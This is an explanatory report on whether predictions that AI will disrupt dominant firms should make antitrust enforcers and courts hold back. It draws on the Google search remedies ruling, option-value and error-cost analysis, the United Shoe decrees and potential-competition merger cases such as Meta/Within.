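# Should Forecasts of Future AI Capabilities Lead Regulators and Courts to Hold Back Today?

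## What it means to hold back because of a forecast

In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia declined to ban Google from paying Apple and other distributors to make it the default search engine. He had found a year earlier that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His main reason for allowing the payments was the harm that a ban would do to the distributors, but he was also more willing to allow them because chatbots such as ChatGPT might come to compete with Google on their own.

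Regulators and judges hold back (lawyers also say "forbear") when they have the power to act but decline to use it, postpone using it or use only part of it. They may do so for ordinary reasons, such as thin evidence or a small budget. A forecast is a more unusual reason, because an official can accept that a problem exists and still hold back, expecting a new technology or firm to remove it without intervention. US regulators relied on such a forecast for broadband in the 2000s. Since 2025 the technology has usually been AI, especially generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and includes chatbots.

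### Monopoly, markets, mergers and remedies

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) does not forbid a firm to be large or even to be the only seller. American law does not recognise "no fault" monopolization, so a court must find wrongful conduct as well as monopoly power (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Under the test in *Monopolization and Related Offenses*, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant holds monopoly power, "the power to control prices or exclude competition", in a relevant market, and that it gained or kept this power by shutting rivals out. A firm that dominates because of a better product, better managers or better luck has not broken the law.

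A relevant market is the set of products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes for one another in a given area, and a firm's share depends on where the court draws the market's boundaries. Google held 89.2% of general search in the United States in 2020. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recorded an OpenAI estimate that, in December 2024, ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market and Google's Gemini about 7%. Google is therefore a monopolist in general search but was, at that date, a minor player in chatbots. Many forecasts about technology imply that these boundaries will move, so that products in separate markets today will compete later. Until they do, lawyers use the term "potential competition" for pressure from a firm or technology that is not yet in the market but may enter it. A nascent competitor is a young firm or technology whose future threat to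 an established firm is real but uncertain.

Officials reviewing a merger have to predict how the combined firm will behave, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The merging firms often argue that the deal will do no lasting harm because new rivals will enter the market. This argument is called the entry defence.

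In a monopolization case, the court first decides whether the firm broke the law, using documents and testimony about past events. If it finds a violation, it then chooses a remedy, an order meant to put matters right, and at this point it too has to look ahead. A behavioural remedy changes the firm's conduct but not its ownership, for instance by prohibiting exclusive contracts. A structural remedy makes the firm sell or separate part of its business. Forecasts can come up at either stage, but there is far more scope for them at the remedy stage. ChatGPT appears twice in Mehta's 2024 ruling on the violation and 28 times in his 2025 ruling on remedies, according to Lima-Strong's *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (2025).

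### Four ways to hold back

The least visible way to hold back is never to open a case. In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) make this choice, as do state attorneys general for their own suits. Hardly any legal standard constrains it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Some of the reasoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*, is that when an agency acts, a court can at least check whether it exceeded its powers, whereas inaction resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict. The presumption gives way where Congress has given the agency guidelines. Otherwise, an official can conclude that AI will end a firm's dominance and never have to defend that prediction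 in court. The White House also has more say over such choices than it used to. The legal news service Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* that a Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the president as the Justice Department already was.

The second form is letting a merger through. American agencies either sue to block a merger, in which case a judge decides, or let it close without formally approving it. The FTC now brings these challenges only in federal court, a policy that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies not to fight, as Law360 reported in *FTC's Ferguson*. The agencies apply the Section 7 test through their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which Ferguson announced in February 2025 would remain the framework for FTC merger review. How closely anyone tests a forecast of new entry therefore depends on whether the agency believes it.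 An agency that is persuaded does not sue, and no judge hears the evidence unless state enforcers or private litigants sue, as The Global Legal Post points out they can. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the competition authority itself rules on the merger and gives reasons, and courts review its decision.

A judge who has already found a violation can hold back by choosing a weaker remedy. The law is more developed here. The remedy must free the market from the illegal conduct, deny the defendant the benefits of its violation and end any practices likely to produce a monopoly again. Judges usually start with an order to stop the conduct, and they have broad discretion to add behavioural remedies that are a reasonable way of undoing its consequences. A structural remedy requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the firm's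 market power.

None of these requirements mentions future technology, but forecasts become relevant through more general advice to judges. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to be cautious and humble when they design antitrust remedies, and remarked that markets often serve consumers better than judges do. But the standard treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp says that plausible doubts should be resolved against the monopolist, because its own conduct made it impossible to know how the market would otherwise have developed. Mehta cites both in his opinion. A judge who cannot tell whether chatbots will unseat a monopolist can therefore cite respected authority for either a lenient or a severe remedy.

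Finally, a legislature or an agency can delay or repeal a rule. A legislature may do this for almost any reason, including a hunch. An agency has to explain its decision, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down arbitrary ones. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that repealing a rule has to meet the same test as adopting one. But courts give agencies latitude over predictive judgments, which are findings about what will happen where complete evidence cannot exist. An agency that explains its forecast and ties it to the record has a fair chance of having its decision upheld, whether or not the forecast comes true.

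### Five claims inside one forecast

"AI will soon make this monopoly irrelevant" sounds like a single prediction. It contains at least five:

1. The capability will exist.
2. Somebody will turn it into a product.
3. People will switch to that product from what they use now.
4. The product will come from a rival and not from the incumbent, the firm that already dominates.
5. All of this will happen soon enough to prevent the harm that worries the regulator.

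Each claim needs its own evidence. A demonstration can show that a capability exists, but it shows little about whether anyone can distribute the product, and nothing about whether customers will abandon a default setting they have never thought about. The claim about rivals is easy to overlook because people who talk about "disruption" tend to assume that the disrupted firm will not adapt. An incumbent with money, data and a large customer base may well be the first to offer the new technology to the public.

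The forecast also depends on all five claims being true. If each has an 80% chance of being true once the ones before it are true, the whole forecast has about a 33% chance. Someone who is rightly confident about the technology may therefore be wrong to be confident about the market.

Search supplies a short example. Suppose that in early 2023, when Microsoft built a language model into its search engine Bing, someone had predicted that this technology would let a rival search engine win business from Google within two years. The capability was real, and Microsoft came to believe that it had closed the quality gap with Google, at least on desktop computers. Yet by the time of Mehta's 2025 ruling no new distributor had made Bing its default, and as far as the court knew Bing had gained no market share from the improvement. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, could not compete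 without wider distribution and left the market. Google meanwhile placed its own AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its results, and its US queries rose by 1.5 to 2%. So the forecast was right about the capability. It was half right about the product, since one of the two rival products did not survive, and it was wrong about switching, about who would benefit and about the timing. (Whether chatbots will replace search engines altogether is a separate forecast, with separate evidence.)

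### What "speculative" means

In this report, a claim is speculative if, when someone relies on it, it rests on expectation rather than on observed entry, switching or investment. Unlike in everyday speech, the word does not imply that the claim is far-fetched, and a speculative claim may be likely or turn out to be true.

A forecast can therefore be speculative in some parts and well supported in others. When Mehta ruled, new chatbots were appearing every few months and OpenAI had recently announced $40 billion in new capital, so there was direct evidence of entry into the chatbot business and investment in it. There was less evidence that users were switching from search engines to chatbots. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots, but the court found that chatbots had not yet taken commercial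 queries, such as searches for things to buy, away from search engines. The prediction that they would was based on executives' expectations.

Investment is the weakest of the three kinds of observation. It shows that investors share the expectation, but they can all be wrong. Switching is the strongest because it is the outcome the forecast predicts.

Forecasts in favour of intervention can be speculative too. The government's economic expert in the Google case estimated that a payment ban could move 31% of queries to rivals, and Mehta called the figure "too speculative". A fair test is how much of each side's argument depends on what has been observed and how much on what is expected.

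### The case for holding back and the case against it

The case for holding back starts with how slowly courts move. The government sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The court found a violation in August 2024 and ordered a remedy in September 2025, and Brookings, in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025), expected that appeals could run until 2027 or 2028. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that innovation moves faster than courts: during the remedies phase, generative AI posed larger threats to Google than industry insiders had recognized at trial a year earlier. An order that fits the old market may not help in the new one, and it may do harm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and depends on Google's payments, warned that losing them could put Firefox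 out of business. A forced sale is also hard to reverse, whereas a judge who waits can still act later if the decree contains a reopener, a provision or power that lets the court revisit its decision when a forecast fails.

Opponents of holding back agree that the future is uncertain but see this as a reason to enforce the law now. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, in *Robust Google Search Antitrust Remedies for an Uncertain AI Future*, argued that uncertainty about AI makes enforcement "more essential, not less", because a monopolist can use its existing power to capture the new technology before it becomes a threat. The institute pointed to testimony that Google had paid Samsung large sums to install the Gemini app, and that phone makers' fear of reprisal from Google had limited the distribution deals open to Perplexity, an AI search company. It also cited IBM, which began to sell its software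 separately from its hardware in 1969, hoping to avoid further antitrust litigation. An independent software industry grew up in the following decade. If that account is right, enforcement helped create the rivals that a government holding back would have been waiting for. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, adds that it is unfair to let a firm that broke the law keep the means it used to do so. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

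The argument from IBM is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to wait, because it makes the forecast depend on the decision. Chatbots may be able to compete with Google only if they can get onto phones and obtain good search data, and a remedy can grant or withhold both. OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT testified that more than half of the prompts it receives would benefit from niche information found only in Google's index of the web. A judge who orders a weaker remedy because he or she expects chatbots to compete with Google may therefore prevent them from competing.

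The slowness of litigation is also a weaker reason to wait than it may seem. A remedy may arrive too late to help, but an enforcer who waits for the forecast to fail before starting a case will lose several more years, while the incumbent keeps collecting data and revenue. Two people who assign the same odds to chatbots displacing search can therefore still disagree about what to do today, because the decision also depends on error cost (the expected loss from each kind of mistake) and option value (what an official gains by postponing a step that is costly or hard to undo).

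## How to calculate whether waiting is justified

The idea of option value comes from a problem about land. Suppose a government can permanently develop a wilderness area now or leave it alone, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the wilderness. Conventional cost-benefit analysis would recommend development whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this rule leads to too much development, because it ignores the value of being able to decide later, when the government knows more. Economists call this "quasi-option value", and it arises even for a decision maker who is indifferent to risk.

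Dixit and Pindyck apply similar reasoning to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), comparing an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Pindyck had explained in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that most investment spending has two features that create such an option: the firm cannot get its money back, and it can delay while it learns about prices, costs and market conditions. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to decide later, and it should count that loss as part of the cost of investing.

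A court considering whether to break up a company is in a similar position. The breakup would impose a cost that nobody can recover, and the court could instead wait to see whether a new technology makes the breakup unnecessary. But the delay has to produce information. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that "there is nothing to be gained by delay" if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

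### Which mistake lasts longer

An enforcer can err by acting against conduct that did not harm competition (a false positive) or by failing to act against conduct that did (a false negative). Under error cost analysis, a good rule minimises the expected cost of both errors plus the cost of the legal process.

In *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984), then a Chicago law professor and later a federal appeals judge, argued that false positives are the more serious error. When a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, the monopolist's high prices eventually attract rivals. When a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, other firms have to give it up too, and the precedent may stand indefinitely, especially if the Supreme Court set it. Easterbrook concluded that markets correct wrongful inaction faster than courts correct wrongful action, though he conceded that the long run "may be a long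 time coming". In *Easterbrook on Errors*, McChesney (2010) extends the argument to cartels, because their members are tempted to cheat on one another.

Jonathan Baker, a law professor at American University, accepts the framework but disputes the facts. Supporters of Easterbrook's view cite General Motors, IBM, Kodak, Xerox and U.S. Steel as near-monopolies that lost their dominance. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, replies that these firms generally stayed dominant for decades. He also cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which had lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust enforcement had ended 80% of them, and many of those would have lasted longer without it. Bad precedents can be shorter-lived. The Supreme Court implicitly overruled one mistaken antitrust decision after seven years and explicitly overruled another after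 ten. A dominant firm may also keep out the technology that was supposed to displace it, as the Lorain Journal, an Ohio newspaper, tried to do with a local radio station.

This evidence is enough to reject a general presumption that markets correct themselves quickly, but it does not justify presuming the opposite. The study covers only cartels that authorities caught, and it measures how long firms can collude, not how long a dominant firm can survive a new technology. Legal precedents can also last a long time. A 1911 Supreme Court rule that stopped manufacturers from setting retail prices survived until 2007, although the Court had narrowed it within a decade and lawyers still disagree about whether it was wrong. An official has to estimate how quickly the market in question will correct itself.

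### A threshold for the forecast

A short calculation can combine both ideas. Suppose a dominant firm causes harm worth *h* a year. Intervention ends the harm immediately at a one-time cost *C*, which includes litigation, disruption to customers and any lost efficiency. A disruptive technology will arrive with probability *p*, and after *t* years everyone will know whether it has. If it has, it ends the harm by itself, and otherwise the regulator intervenes then.

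Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs *ht* for certain, because the harm continues in the meantime, and then a further *C* if the disruption fails to arrive. So the regulator should wait only if

*ht* + (1 − *p*)*C* < *C*

which simplifies to

*p* > *ht*/*C*.

Waiting allows *ht* of harm and saves *pC* in expectation. The rule holds where acting later would still be worth its cost, which means that *h*(*T* − *t*) must exceed *C* if the harm would otherwise last *T* years in total.

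Suppose the harm is $100 million a year, intervention costs $250 million, the answer will be known in two years, and the horizon is six years. Waiting two years would allow $200 million of harm, so the threshold is 200/250, or 0.8. Intervening after two years would still prevent $400 million of harm at a cost of $250 million, so the condition holds.

A threshold of 0.8 is high. The claim that AI will soon make a monopoly irrelevant contains five predictions. For there to be an 80% chance that all five come true, each needs a chance of about 96%, given that the ones before it are true. Also, *p* is the probability that the disruption arrives *if the regulator does nothing*, so an official should not use an industry forecast that assumes enforcement.

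The threshold also depends heavily on how long the answer takes to arrive. If the answer took one year, the threshold would fall to 0.4. At two and a half years the threshold reaches 1, and even complete confidence in the technology would not justify waiting.

The same numbers show the difference between the two kinds of option value, which are easy to confuse. Suppose *p* = 0.85. An official who had to choose now or never would act, because acting costs 250 and never acting costs 200 + 0.15 × 400 = 260. An official who can decide again in two years should wait, at an expected cost of 200 + 0.15 × 250 = 237.5. The ability to postpone is therefore worth 250 − 237.5 = 12.5, which is the option value that Dixit and Pindyck measure. The quasi-option value is 22.5, the difference between waiting with the prospect of learning (237.5) and waiting without it (260). Traeger (2013), in *What's the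 Option?*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already postponed, so it cannot justify postponement on its own. The official still has to compare it with the gain from acting today, which here is 10 (260 − 250).

Now suppose that waiting carries a 50% risk of losing the power to act. A new administration may drop the case, for instance, or two merging firms may combine their operations so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. If the power has gone and the disruption has not arrived, the remaining 400 of harm runs its course. A failed forecast then costs an average of 325 instead of 250, and the regulator should wait only if

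200 + 325(1 − *p*) < 250

or *p* > 0.846. The threshold has risen to about 0.85. If the regulator were certain to lose the power, it would be 0.875, the same as for a choice between now and never. These increases look small only because the threshold was high to begin with. An official who waits on a weaker forecast loses more: at *p* = 0.5, the risk of losing the power adds 37.5 to the expected cost of waiting, compared with about 11 at *p* = 0.85.

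### Irreversible intervention and irreversible harm

Waiting is easier to justify when the intervention would be irreversible, and harder to justify when the harm would be. Small changes to the example show how strong both effects are.

The threshold of 0.8 applies only if none of the cost *C* can be recovered. Suppose instead that the regulator can recover a share *r* of it by lifting the order when the disruption arrives. Waiting then saves only *pC*(1 − *r*), and the threshold becomes *ht*/[*C*(1 − *r*)]. The threshold rises to 0.89 if *r* is a tenth, and to 1 if *r* is a fifth, at which point waiting is never justified. Postponing a conduct rule that a court can cancel is therefore much harder to justify than postponing a forced sale.

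If waiting also causes an irreversible loss *K*, which neither the disruption nor a later order can repair, the threshold becomes (*ht* + *K*)/*C*. A loss of 25, equal to three months of the ordinary harm, raises the threshold to 0.9, and a loss of 50 raises it to 1.

Officials will disagree about what belongs in each category. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that "irreversibility" is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in some sense permanent. It is more useful to ask how hard it would be to restore the earlier position. Neeva's exit from search was hard to reverse, and it counts towards *K* to the extent that Google's illegal conduct caused it. A conduct rule can also do lasting damage. If a payment ban had closed Firefox, lifting the ban would not have brought the browser back.

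Climate economists face the same trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise on whether a planner should cut emissions now or first wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds. Waiting can be better when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points make early action more valuable.

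### When the new technology is the source of the harm

The calculation so far treats the new technology as the expected cure. But AI may also cause the harm that worries a regulator. In that case, restricting AI keeps the regulator's options open, while widespread adoption may remove them.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this situation. In the model, each of many sectors in an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, but people think a disaster less likely the longer they go without one. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability at the time.

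In the model, gradual adoption is best. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to strike at that moment, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much it would then lose. If sectors differ only in potential damage, the least dangerous ones switch first, and others follow as confidence grows. As an invented example, suppose people initially see a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disastrous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, they should lower their estimate from 20% to about 8%, by Bayes' rule.

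The model's most surprising result is that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, except perhaps in the early years. This is because the damage grows with the technology's capability, and because a short delay loses little of the technology's total value when output is growing almost as fast as people discount the future. Firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this. If regulators cannot tailor their rules, they can still improve the outcome by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

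This result is a problem for anyone who cites rapid progress in AI as a reason to postpone rules on it. But it does not apply to monopoly cases, and it depends on the strong assumptions that the damage from a disaster would be at least as large as the technology's benefits and that some sectors would be unable to stop using the technology afterward. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

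They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly through use, slow adoption delays the information as well as the harm. Gans (2024) studies how learning about potential harms should affect the rate of AI adoption, and later work classes his model as one of learning by doing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) allows for learning both through use and independently of it. Wider use of a dangerous technology may be irreversible, while waiting delays the gains from a safe one. Koh proposes an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can scale up in a given period. This gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm's preferences and however the firm learns. It is an attractive middle course between prohibition and doing nothing for a regulator who does not know how the evidence will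 arrive.

### United Shoe Machinery, 1953–1969

Waiting has option value only if somebody can make a different decision later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal for the conditions: a credible right to act, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful decision at the end. Companies in the model can also pay for a small pilot, which is worth the money only because it improves their position when they decide. A regulator could similarly collect evidence on entry and switching while it waits. But it also needs a legal way to revisit the decision, and the history of the United Shoe Machinery Corporation shows how difficult that can be.

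In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953), Charles Wyzanski, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, found that United had an illegal monopoly. The company held about 85% of the US market for shoe machinery and had used restrictive leases to keep it. But Wyzanski refused the government's request to divide United into three. He thought the proposal unrealistic because United made all its machines in a single plant, with one foundry and one laboratory. He added that judges' prophecies about the economy "are not guided by unusually subtle judgment". He instead ordered United to offer for sale every machine that it leased, shorten its leases, charge separately for repairs and license its patents. United also had to give up some of its business in supplies such as nails and eyelets.

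The *Final Decree* (1953) set a review for ten years after it took effect, when both sides had to report on the results and could ask for changes. The Supreme Court affirmed the decree in *United Shoe Machinery Corp. v. United States* (1954).

By 1963 United's share had fallen to about 62%. Fifty-six companies had entered the market, though none offered a wide range of machines, and newer ways of attaching soles, such as injection moulding, had taken business from the techniques that United dominated. In January 1965 the government reported that United still controlled the market, and it asked the court to split the company in two.

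Wyzanski (1967), in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, again refused to dissolve the company. He wrote that the decree, "aided by new technology", had eroded United's power, and that a well-financed challenger could enter where competition was still weak. He conceded that not dissolving the company in 1953 might have been an error. But he believed he could change the decree only on a clear showing of grievous wrong caused by unforeseen conditions, and he had foreseen slow progress.

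Judge Wyzanski held back because he expected a rival to emerge. Part of that expectation was well supported, since customers had adopted new technology that United did not control. But the well-financed challenger had not appeared, which Wyzanski himself attributed to the industry's low returns. United's market share also fell by only 23 percentage points in ten years, with a decree in force, which is much slower than Easterbrook's argument would lead one to hope.

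In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the strict test applied to defendants who wanted to escape a decree and did not prevent the government from asking for one that worked. If the decree had failed to restore workable competition, the district court had a duty to order stronger relief, and would have had that duty even without a review clause. Justice Abe Fortas wrote, "A decade is enough." The Court left the district court to decide whether the decree had failed, but the parties settled first. The *Supplemental Judgment* (1969) gave United two years to sell machine models that brought in $8.5 million a year, enough to reduce its share to 33% or less.

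The government did get its second decision, but four years after the review date. The calculation should include such delays. If a regulator in the worked example needs one more year of litigation after the forecast fails, the loss from the failure rises from 250 to 350, and the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. This increase is slightly larger than the one from a 50% risk of losing the power altogether.

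### Review dates, sunset clauses and triggers

A court or legislature can arrange the later decision in advance, and the main choice is what happens if nobody acts. Under a review clause like United Shoe's, the original decree continues until one side asks for a change and persuades the judge. Mehta has said he is prepared to revisit a payment ban on Google, but to get one, the government would likewise have to return to court and show that competition had not recovered.

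A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The 1969 judgment barred United for five years from selling the models it had given up, and required it to license its patents for at most ten years. Clauses like these prevent an intervention from outlasting its purpose. A regulator who holds back because of a forecast needs the exemption to expire instead, so that the ordinary rule applies unless the firm that benefits from the forecast can prove that the disruption has arrived.

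A trigger specifies a condition, such as a market share, and what will follow if the condition is met. This settles whether to act, but the parties will still argue about measurement. In 1963 United had about 62% of the market by revenue and 51.7% of the machines shipped that year, but it had leased or sold only 47% of the machines in shoe factories. A trigger set at 50% would have required action under the first two measures but not the third. The 1969 judgment avoided this argument by converting its 33% target into a dollar amount for a year that had already ended. Laws that apply only to AI models above a set level of capability are also triggers, and need an agreed measure of capability.

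*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI development and points out that each rule fixes one outcome but leaves another uncertain. The same applies to all these devices. A date limits how long the public waits, but not how much harm it suffers in that time. A trigger limits how bad the market can become before somebody acts, but if the measure stays just short of the limit, the wait can go on indefinitely. A regulator can set both and act on whichever comes first. It can often take the date from the forecast, since a firm that predicts new rivals within two years has little ground to object to an exemption that expires then.

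## What merger law requires before a predicted rival counts

Judges rarely put a number on a forecast, but in merger cases American courts have had to say how likely a rival's entry must be before it can affect the outcome. An enforcer may argue that the buyer would otherwise have entered the market itself, so the deal removes a future competitor. The merging firms may argue that another firm will enter, which is known as the entry defence.

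The enforcer's argument takes two forms. Under the doctrine of perceived potential competition, the buyer already holds prices down because the firms in the market fear that it will enter. Under the doctrine of actual potential competition, the buyer may have no effect today but would enter later if it could not make the purchase. It might start a new business (*de novo* entry) or buy a small firm and expand it (a toehold acquisition). Both doctrines apply only where a few firms dominate, because an extra rival would add little to a market that is already competitive.

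### Firms waiting at the edge of the market

In 1960 two chemical companies, Pennsalt and Olin Mathieson, formed a joint venture to make sodium chlorate in Kentucky. Two other firms made more than 90% of sodium chlorate sales in the south-eastern United States. The trial judge dismissed the government's challenge because he did not believe that both partners would have built their own plants. In *United States v. Penn-Olin Chemical Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court told him to consider whether one partner might have built a plant while the other remained a threat to enter the market. The judge then found that probably neither would have built a plant alone, and in 1967 an evenly divided Supreme Court let his ruling stand.

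*FTC v. Procter & Gamble Co.* (1967) concerned Procter's purchase of Clorox, which sold nearly half of the country's liquid bleach. An appeals court had rejected the FTC's finding that Procter was a potential entrant, because nothing showed that it had ever intended to make bleach itself. The Supreme Court reinstated the finding and later listed its reasons in *United States v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1973): firms in the industry acted on what they expected potential as well as actual competitors to do, Procter faced no significant barriers to entry, few other companies were likely to enter, and Procter was the most likely entrant.

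Falstaff was the fourth-largest brewer in the United States but sold no beer in New England. In 1965 it bought Narragansett, the region's largest seller, which had about 20% of a market where the top eight sellers held 81.2%. Falstaff's managers had consistently refused to enter New England unless they could buy a brewery with a strong distribution system, so the trial judge concluded that Falstaff was not a potential competitor. The Supreme Court held that the purchase was suspect, whatever the managers intended, if "rational beer merchants in New England" would have thought that Falstaff might well build a brewery to supply the region.

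This test turns part of the forecast into a question about the present, because a court can in principle observe how incumbents regard an outsider and whether they charge less because of it. In practice the evidence may be thin. When the case went back to the trial judge, the government offered no new evidence, and in *United States of America v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1974) he ruled for the brewer again. The only witness on how incumbents had regarded Falstaff, a former Narragansett executive, said it had been "no threat". Falstaff had no distributors in New England, and its own breweries were running at full capacity, so it could not have tested the market by shipping beer from them.

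The judge also took events since the purchase as proof of strong competition. Beer prices had stayed stable despite rising costs, and Narragansett's share had fallen from 21.5% in 1964 to 15.5% in 1969. But the two leading national brewers had raised their combined share from 16.5% to 35.8% over the same period, so it is less clear that New England did not need another large rival.

### Firms that would have entered later

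Actual potential competition requires a longer chain of inference. A judge has to decide whether the buyer would enter the market another way if the merger did not happen, and whether its entry would make much difference.

The leading case is *United States v. Marine Bancorporation* (1974). The National Bank of Commerce, based in Seattle, had 107 branches in Washington State but none in Spokane, some 280 miles away. It agreed to merge with the Washington Trust Bank, which held 18.6% of Spokane's deposits and was one of three banking groups that together held about 92%. The government argued that if the courts blocked the merger, the Seattle bank could help found a new Spokane bank and buy it later, or buy one of two small banks already there.

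The Supreme Court set two preconditions for this theory. The buyer must have "available feasible means" of entering other than the merger, and those means must offer "a substantial likelihood" of making the market less concentrated or bringing other significant benefits. The government's evidence on the first condition was unpersuasive, and it failed to prove the second, mainly because of state law. A Washington bank could enter a city that already had banks only by buying one, and it could not then open more branches there. The Seattle bank would therefore have been limited to the branches of whatever small bank it bought. Another large group had entered Spokane this way in 1964, and eight years later it held 2.2% of the city's deposits.

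The government also argued that fear of the Seattle bank was already keeping Spokane's banks competitive. Its only hard evidence was a 1962 memorandum by someone who worked for the Seattle bank, not for any of the Spokane banks.

The Court did not decide whether actual potential competition is a valid theory, because the preconditions were missing. It had left the question open in *Falstaff* a year earlier and has never fully endorsed the doctrine. Lower courts have applied it anyway, as Judge Edward Davila of the federal court for Northern California recounts in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2023). One such court ordered Phillips Petroleum to divest assets on this theory, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 1974.

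These courts disagree about how probable the entry must be. The Fifth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, requires a "reasonable probability", which it explained in 1981 as somewhat above 50%. The Eighth Circuit asked in the same year whether the firm would "probably" have entered, and the Second Circuit asked in 1982 whether it "would likely" have done so in the near future. The Fourth Circuit demanded "strict proof" in 1977. The FTC adopted "clear proof" in a 1984 ruling on one of its own administrative cases, and defendants have since quoted that standard against it. If a judge thought entry was 60% likely, the government might therefore win in one part of the country and lose in another.

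### Meta and Within, 2021–2026

In October 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook and maker of the Quest virtual-reality (VR) headsets, agreed to buy Within. Within's main product was Supernatural, a subscription app offering VR workouts with filmed trainers. Supernatural earned 82.4% of the revenue from apps designed for exercise in VR. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, was 6,917. The federal antitrust agencies then considered a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500. In July 2022 the FTC asked a court for a preliminary injunction to stop the deal until the agency could hold its own administrative trial. It argued that without the deal, Meta would have built a competing app.

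Davila agreed with the FTC on much of the law. He accepted its definition of the market, declined to reject the doctrine of actual potential competition, and rejected "clear proof" in favour of the Fifth Circuit's standard, which he described as "a likelihood noticeably greater than fifty percent". He would first consider objective evidence of Meta's ability and incentive to enter the market. If that was inconclusive, he would consider what Meta's employees had written at the time. He gave little weight to their later testimony in court.

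The objective evidence was mixed. Meta had spent more than $12.4 billion on VR in a single year and had plenty of engineers, but it had no experience of creating workouts and no studio to film them in. Its incentives were mixed too. Making its own app would have helped it design fitness hardware, and fitness attracted women and older people, who were less likely to use VR. But Meta sold the headsets, so unlike the usual potential entrant, it would gain from a popular fitness app even if another company made it.

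The FTC's best evidence concerned Beat Saber, the best-selling VR app of all time, in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Meta had owned the studio behind it since 2019. In February 2021 Rade Stojsavljevic, who ran Meta's in-house game studios, thought of turning Beat Saber into a fitness app in partnership with Peloton. At a meeting in March he was told to prepare a proposal. He never accepted a consultant's offer to research the idea for $23,500, and the records contain no further discussion until June, when Meta had begun to pursue Within. Another executive called the long effort to get a fitness version of Beat Saber a "perpetual white whale quest". A strategy paper written for the March meeting listed five options, including buying Within, expanding Beat Saber and doing nothing, but it did not list building a new app from scratch.

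Davila concluded that Meta would probably not have entered on its own. He required the FTC to identify a feasible way for Meta to enter, and held that money and enthusiasm were not enough. He also rejected the argument that a company with Meta's resources would eventually have found a way in, citing an earlier ruling that a finding of probable entry needs a time estimate "related to the near future". He set aside the possibility that Meta would have bought a different fitness company, because the FTC had built its case on Meta developing its own app. The claim of perceived competition failed because Within's recorded worries about Beat Saber mostly dated from before Supernatural's launch in April 2020, and there was no evidence that Within had changed its behaviour because of Meta.

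This reasoning is weakest in what it infers from the lack of a plan. A company that expects to buy the market leader has little reason to plan how to compete with it, so its files will contain little about what it would do if a court blocked the purchase. Davila recognized part of this problem, warning that requiring a developed plan would reward executives who decide on a merger in haste without exploring the alternatives. Yet the abandoned $23,500 study and the lack of further discussion after it counted heavily against the FTC.

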